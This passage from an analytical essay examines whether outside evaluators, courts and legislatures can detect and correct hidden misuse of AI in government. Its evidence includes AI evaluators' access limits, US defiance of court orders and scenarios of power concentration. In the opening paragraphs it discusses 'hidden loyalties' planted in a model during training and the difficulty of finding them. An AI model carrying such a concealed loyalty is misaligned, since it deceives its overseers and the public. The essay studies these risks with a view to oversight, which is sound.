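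METR's staff can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. The ban on customer data protects privacy, but it also means METR could not have found the road minister's corrupt instruction if she had typed it into Anthropic's model herself. METR's staff are better placed to look for a loyalty that somebody planted during training, provided they can search the training data. Even then, six people would need a lot of help from AI to search the data thoroughly, and they would have to decide whose AI to trust.

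SecureBio, another evaluator, works on biological risks. It has narrower access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also evaluating Anthropic's models. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it is paying for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic accounts for only a small part of Accenture's revenue, so this may not amount to dependence. But according to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it examines.

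OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the choices but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Both companies choose their own evaluators and, according to Reuters, had sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but in Forethought's scenario the person most likely to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system is an executive, who would presumably have some influence over which evaluators the company admits and how long they stay.

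The one-page White House accord extends outside scrutiny to more companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the reports. The committee could help guard against an executive who is hiding something, because its members don't work for him. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and neither names auditors nor sets detailed standards for what they must test. The dangers it lists are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems. Secret loyalties are not listed, so they could be covered only by the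 general promise to make sure that models behave as intended.

The federal government may eventually ask for more. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027. An order that Trump issued in June already lets the government examine advanced models before their release, but that scheme is voluntary too.

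Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that provides for audits of AI developers from 2028. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a promise, but this is only one state's law, and its first results are a long way off. The draft Great American AI Act, which would override state rules for three years, might also suspend SB 315. If Congress passed that bill in 2027 and it covered the Illinois law, the override could last until 2030.

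## Whether exposure leads to correction

Even if an evaluator proves that a model has a hidden loyalty, someone has to stop the government or company from using it. A court can order this, but it depends on others to enforce the order. In the United States, the marshals who enforce judges' orders belong to the Justice Department, whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. Whether the fifth condition holds therefore depends on why powerful people obey rulings they could defy.

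### Why governments obey

One reason is that a ruler needs other people to carry out the defiance. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor who wanted the White House tapes. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor. But the public knew that the government's two most senior lawyers had given up their jobs over the order, and after three days of protest Nixon agreed to hand over the first tapes. If software had processed the dismissal, Nixon would not have needed either man to carry it out, and neither would have had to give up his job.

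Elections give a government another reason to obey the courts, since voters can punish it if it doesn't. But voters may not want to. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates and reported in 2020 that only a small fraction put democratic principles ahead of party and policy.

The political scientist Barry Weingast gave a more general answer in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler can abuse one group of citizens as long as another doesn't join it in resisting. Suppose the victims lose 3 from the abuse, each group that resists loses 1, and the ruler backs down only if both resist. Victims who resist alone lose 4 instead of 3, so they keep quiet unless they expect help. The other group gains nothing today by helping, so it should help only if resisting now would protect it later and it sees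 more than a one-in-three chance of being the next victim. The ruler can also buy that group's support with a share of the proceeds, much as the 500 winning towns in the road scheme have little reason to side with the 3,500 losers.

Weingast concluded that citizens can restrain a ruler only if they agree on what counts as an abuse, and that a constitution can give them a shared standard. James Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) adds that an election calendar serves a similar purpose. People who have experienced a government differently may disagree about whether it deserves to fall, but they all see at once if it cancels an election. Subtle fraud is more dangerous because nobody can be sure that others have noticed it, and a secret instruction to a model resembles subtle fraud more than a cancelled election.

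### What publication adds

Suppose the losing towns could make the minister rerun the ranking by withholding traffic data her ministry needs. A town that did this alone would risk its other grants, so each mayor will join only if she expects at least 1,000 others to. If an auditor privately sends all 3,500 mayors proof of the scheme, each may still stay quiet because she thinks few others know. If a newspaper then prints the same proof on its front page, each mayor knows that the others have seen it and that they know she has too. This common knowledge can lead enough mayors to withhold the data, even though they have learned nothing new about the scheme itself.

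South Korea showed how quickly correction can follow exposure. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. People watched live as legislators climbed the fence, and within about three hours all 190 members present had voted to end martial law. A special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out and that he did not obey. Yoon agreed to lift martial law before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. But the public didn't have to uncover anything, because Yoon had announced martial law on television.

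Publication is less effective when people dispute the evidence. If half the mayors believe the minister's claim that the leaked prompt is a forgery, they all know about the story but don't agree that she is guilty. A court ruling helps because it is simpler to judge whether she obeyed it than whether the ranking was fair. But even obedience can be hard to judge when the system is hidden. If a judge orders a new ranking, the minister could run it with an instruction to seek "regional balance" and report that she had complied, and someone would have to detect the scheme again.

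### American court orders since 2025

The best-documented recent evidence on obedience to court orders comes from the United States. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) describes an Associated Press review of President Trump's first 15 months back in office. In at least 31 lawsuits, district judges had ruled that the administration was violating an order. That is about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations during the full terms of other recent administrations, including Trump's first.

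WTOP News' *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration’s defiance of lower court orders* (2026) explains that the reporters started with cases compiled by nonpartisan watchdogs, then looked for more in news reports and checked those against court records. This method should have produced few false positives but would miss violations nobody complained about. The comparison with earlier presidents is weaker because it relies on experts' memories rather than a similar search.

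Other counts use different criteria. AlterNet's *'Shocking': New report reveals scope of Trump's 'intentional noncompliance' with courts* reports on a *Washington Post* analysis that counted accusations of defiance. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026) counts cases in which judges voiced concern about noncompliance, whether or not they made a formal finding. It lists immigration detention cases separately because there are so many. Separate figures for those cases exist for Minnesota and New Jersey. The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures* cites a list that a federal judge in Minnesota compiled, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project describes how a New Jersey judge made the government review its own conduct.

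| Test for inclusion | Cases covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation of defiance | Lawsuits with substantive rulings | About a third of more than 160 |
| Judge's ruling that the government violated an order | Lawsuits over policy, to April 2026 | 31, or about 1 in 8 of those with a block |
| Judge's concern about noncompliance | Lawsuits other than detention cases, to March 2026 | 34 |
| Noncompliance in detention cases | Nationwide, to June 2026 | At least 740 |
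| Judge's list of violations | Minnesota detention cases | 210 violations in 143 cases |
| Government's own review | New Jersey detention cases | 52 violations in 547 cases |

The gap between the last two rows is smaller than it looks because the Minnesota list includes only cases with a violation, while the New Jersey review also covers cases in which officials obeyed. Even so, the New Jersey rate of one violation for every ten or eleven cases is a poor record for a government reporting on itself, and the judge told officials to explain how they would do better.

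The White House says it complies with lawful rulings and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. Higher courts sided at least partly with the administration in 15 of the 31 lawsuits, and Colorado Politics' *Appellate court slap downs in Trump cases highlight mounting tension* (2026) reports that it had won 25 of 29 matters in the Supreme Court by March 2026. Will Chamberlain, of a conservative legal group, told the Associated Press that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". This record is a good reason not to treat every violation as proof that the underlying policy was illegal. But a party normally has to obey an order until a court lifts it, and the administration eventually backed down in only about a third of the 31 lawsuits.

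One case shows why both sides feel wronged. In December 2025 Judge Sunshine Sykes rejected the policy of holding immigrants without a chance of bond. A senior Justice Department official insisted that her ruling wasn't binding, and detention without bond hearings continued around the country. In February she required hearings nationwide and accused officials of trying to erode the separation of powers. The next month an appeals court blocked that decision, finding that she had probably exceeded her authority by applying it nationwide.

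Judges have responded by trusting the government less. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026), published at the end of October, describes the government's conduct as the reason courts no longer presume that officials acted properly. This distrust could make hidden decisions easier to uncover, as happened when Judge McMahon refused to accept 27 documents as the complete record of the humanities grants. Penalties remain uncommon, but in October a Pennsylvania judge held three senior officials in civil contempt after immigration authorities rearrested a man whom a court had freed and then repeatedly failed to explain why (Boyle, 2026, *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case*).

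Some of the violations seem to come from disorder, with officials handling so many orders that they break some without deciding to. Immigration detention petitions rose from 66 in January 2025 to 6,621 a year later. In December 2026 Judge Jason Pulliam, a Trump appointee, wrote that violations had reached "a nearly unimaginable level". But he accepted that the officials who deported one man to Honduras despite the judge's order had not meant to defy it, and he held nobody in contempt.

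In seven out of eight lawsuits in which a court blocked a government action, reporters found no ruling that officials had violated the block, which is encouraging. But these lawsuits were over visible conduct, and the people who brought them could tell when the government had ignored a ruling. Compliance could be worse for secret conduct, because nobody would be checking.

Research on other countries links strong courts to the survival of democracy. In *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), Vanessa Boese and colleagues found that, since 1900, only about one in five democracies avoided breakdown once a decline had begun. Strong judicial constraints on the executive were associated with better odds of survival both before and after a decline began, while wealth was associated with better odds only before. This doesn't prove that the courts were the cause, since countries with strong courts tend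 to have other strengths. More hopefully, a later study by Marina Nord and colleagues found that 52% of declines since 1900 eventually turned around, as did 73% of those in the last 30 years. But the study includes countries where democracy had already collapsed, so many of these recoveries had a long correction lag.

### More decisions before anyone stops them

Delay becomes more expensive as decisions speed up. If a practice does harm at a steady rate, then

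total harm = decisions per day × average harm per decision × (detection lag + correction lag)

with both lags in days and the correction lag running until the practice ends. Suppose a benefits office makes 50 decisions a day, gets one in ten wrong, and costs each person it wrongs €200. The average harm is €20 per decision. If outsiders take three years to prove the fault and another year to end it, the practice runs for 1,460 days and does €1.46 million of harm. With software that makes 5,000 decisions a day and the same error rate and lags, the harm is €146 million. To keep it at €1.46 million, the two lags together would have to shrink from four years to about two weeks.

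The lags might shrink, because more victims would make more complaints. Perhaps outsiders can prove a fault after a certain number of decisions, however long those take. The office made 54,750 decisions in its first three years, and the software would make that many in 11 days.

| | Decisions per day | Detection lag | Correction lag | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 50 | 3 years | 1 year | €1.46 million |
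| Software, same lags | 5,000 | 3 years | 1 year | €146 million |
| Software, faster detection | 5,000 | 11 days | 1 year | €37.6 million |
| Software, faster detection and correction | 5,000 | 11 days | 30 days | €4.1 million |

If only detection gets faster, 97% of the remaining harm happens after everyone knows about the fault. That is discouraging because the correction lag was more than five years in each of the four welfare scandals, although some of those practices had stopped long before the repairs were complete. McMahon acted much faster, temporarily blocking the grant cancellations within four months. Faster detection also depends on victims knowing they have lost something, and the towns that the minister did not invite don't know this.

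Software could also make fewer mistakes. If its error rate were one in 1,000 instead of one in ten, it could make a hundred times as many decisions without doing more harm than before. Greater accuracy would reduce only the harm from mistakes, because a more accurate model would also be better at favouring marginal districts. The formula also understates the harm when losses build up over time. If a person wrongly refused a benefit loses money every day until someone repairs the error, early victims lose the most, and total harm grows with the square of the delay. Halving the delay would cut the harm to a quarter.

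In a March 2026 working draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe the same imbalance in many parts of government. AI greatly reduces the effort needed to produce a decision, a submission or a fake, while the effort needed to check and correct one falls more slowly. They expect the volume of decisions, together with opacity and restricted access, to overwhelm overseers even if AI never replaces most workers.

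Ordinary advertising offers a small example. Common Dreams' *Trump DOJ Apologizes After Taxpayer-Funded Propaganda Ads Defy Judge's Order to Stop* reports that a judge ordered the administration one Sunday in October 2026 to stop running publicly funded commercials that praised the president. Television stations broadcast two of them nearly 400 times that evening. On Monday the Justice Department apologised, blaming an email its lawyers had seen late, and officials told the contractor to stop. The correction lag of about a day was very short compared with those in the earlier tables, but viewers had already seen the commercials.

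A single irreversible act leaves even less time for correction. Jouvenal (2026) reports in *Trump keeps losing in court* that government lawyers had promised to notify a judge before work began on a public golf course in Washington. They then gave notice abruptly, and workers bulldozed 400 trees over a holiday weekend. The road scheme also leaves little time because the ministry pays all 500 towns at once.

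A legislature can limit such harm without speeding up the courts. It could let a new system decide only 1,000 cases until an independent auditor has checked them, which would cap the harm in the benefits example at €20,000. Amsterdam's three-month trial of its welfare model worked roughly like this, and the city dropped the model. For one-off payments, a compulsory wait between the ranking and the transfer would also limit the harm. These rules delay good decisions too, so they make most sense where mistakes are hard to undo.

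### Whether governments will still need their citizens

Everything so far assumes that a government has something to fear from people who resist. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that this will last. They argue that people influence the state deliberately, through votes and protests, and also because it needs them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that impoverishes its workers, for example, loses tax revenue. They think this dependence may be the more important source of influence.

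If AI did most of the work, governments could tax its profits instead of wages, and software could administer the laws and guard the buildings. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. No one would have to plot this, because competition with other states and the promise of cheaper services would push governments toward it. Elections might continue but matter less and less. In terms of Weingast's model, both groups of citizens could then resist together and the ruler would still not need to back down.

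This danger differs from a hidden scheme because citizens might know exactly what the government was doing and still have no means of changing it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a version of this to the podcast host Qureshi. In her scenario, Americans keep the vote, but parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. The candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Qureshi asked how far anyone could stop power from concentrating, rather than just change who holds it. Hadshar replied that many people each have a little power today and that AI might help them coordinate.

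The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil and minerals had not generally made them less democratic. Michael Ross disagrees, and finds that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in who pays for them. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. Most no longer work, yet governments court them because they vote. But they live in countries where most other adults do work, so they can't show what would happen if hardly anyone did.

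In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute forecasts that AI will transform society quickly. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting organisations to adopt those products, which requires changes to procedures, training and rules. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous, and they think many people's jobs will come to consist of supervising AI. On this view, legislatures and courts will have decades to adapt.

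The two sides divide mainly over how quickly and how completely AI will replace people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can't settle this, but it favours Narayanan and Kapoor on one point, because states still depend heavily on their citizens. The American government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls. Yet it violated court orders while it depended on its citizens, so dependence alone doesn't guarantee that a government will obey the courts.

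Shallower adoption has been faster. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) reports that the federal inventories listed more than 1,700 uses of AI for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, and agencies labelled only 445 of the uses "high-impact". But a group that wants to make hidden decisions doesn't have to wait for the whole civil service to reorganise. Fox needed only a spreadsheet and a ChatGPT account, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives little reason to expect protection against that.

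### Whether overseers will have equally good AI

A slow transition would still be dangerous if one side got the best tools first. Forethought argues that access to the most capable AI could narrow to a few people. Rising costs may reduce the number of leading developers, who already use their models internally for months before releasing them. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in capability. Company executives or heads of state might also demand versions that nobody else can use, and conceal how capable those versions are.

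If the executive branch alone had such a system, it could search the law for loopholes, prepare a new version of each policy before a court had finished reviewing the last one, and plan a media campaign against the judge. A legislative committee with weaker tools might not understand what it was reviewing. Hadshar observes that checks and balances evolved for human speeds and abilities, and she wants several branches of government to have the best AI. She also warns that measures meant to restrain companies can strengthen the government officials who supervise those companies.

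Caputo, a law professor, starts from an older version of this imbalance. Governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but the more expert an agency becomes, the less a judge or legislator can follow what it does. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts have responded by requiring agencies to keep records and give reasons, and the amount of material has grown. Changing one number in an American air-pollution standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks AI could make all this easier to understand by translating technical material and identifying the assumptions on which a decision depends.

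Caputo proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, versions and monitoring, and courts would treat it as part of the administrative record. An update that in effect changed a rule would require the same procedure as changing the rule openly. Judges would defer to an agency if it had properly audited its system, rather than because it claimed expertise. He says agencies could build the basic arrangement with existing technology. He considers a further idea, using AI research to verify the substance of an agency's reasoning, more speculative.

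The dossier would be a clear improvement on 27 uninformative documents, particularly if software recorded every instruction automatically. Deferring to audits is riskier. The road model gave the right outcome to 3,800 of 4,000 towns, so an accuracy audit would rate it 95% accurate, and a judge might have less reason to look for the minister's private instruction. An audit would have to test for improper influences as well as errors.

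The difference between Forethought's fear and Caputo's hope is whether overseers will get comparable AI and the records to use it on. So far, getting comparable AI has been less of a problem than getting records. Fox used a product that anyone could buy, and the Pentagon told Anthropic that it had many other suppliers. No government is known to have had a decisive AI advantage over its own courts or legislature. But outsiders cannot see what many official users do with AI. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and the claimants in the grants case had trouble getting the files, not reading them.

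The executive may also be losing independent people who could use such tools. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo reads the ruling as an attempt to clarify who is responsible for decisions. It does make the president easier to blame, but it also makes it easier for him to remove an agency head who wants to investigate the White House. The president can't dismiss members of congressional committees. From January 2027 the committees' new Democratic chairs will be able to subpoena prompts and logs, and their staff could search them with much the same models that officials use.
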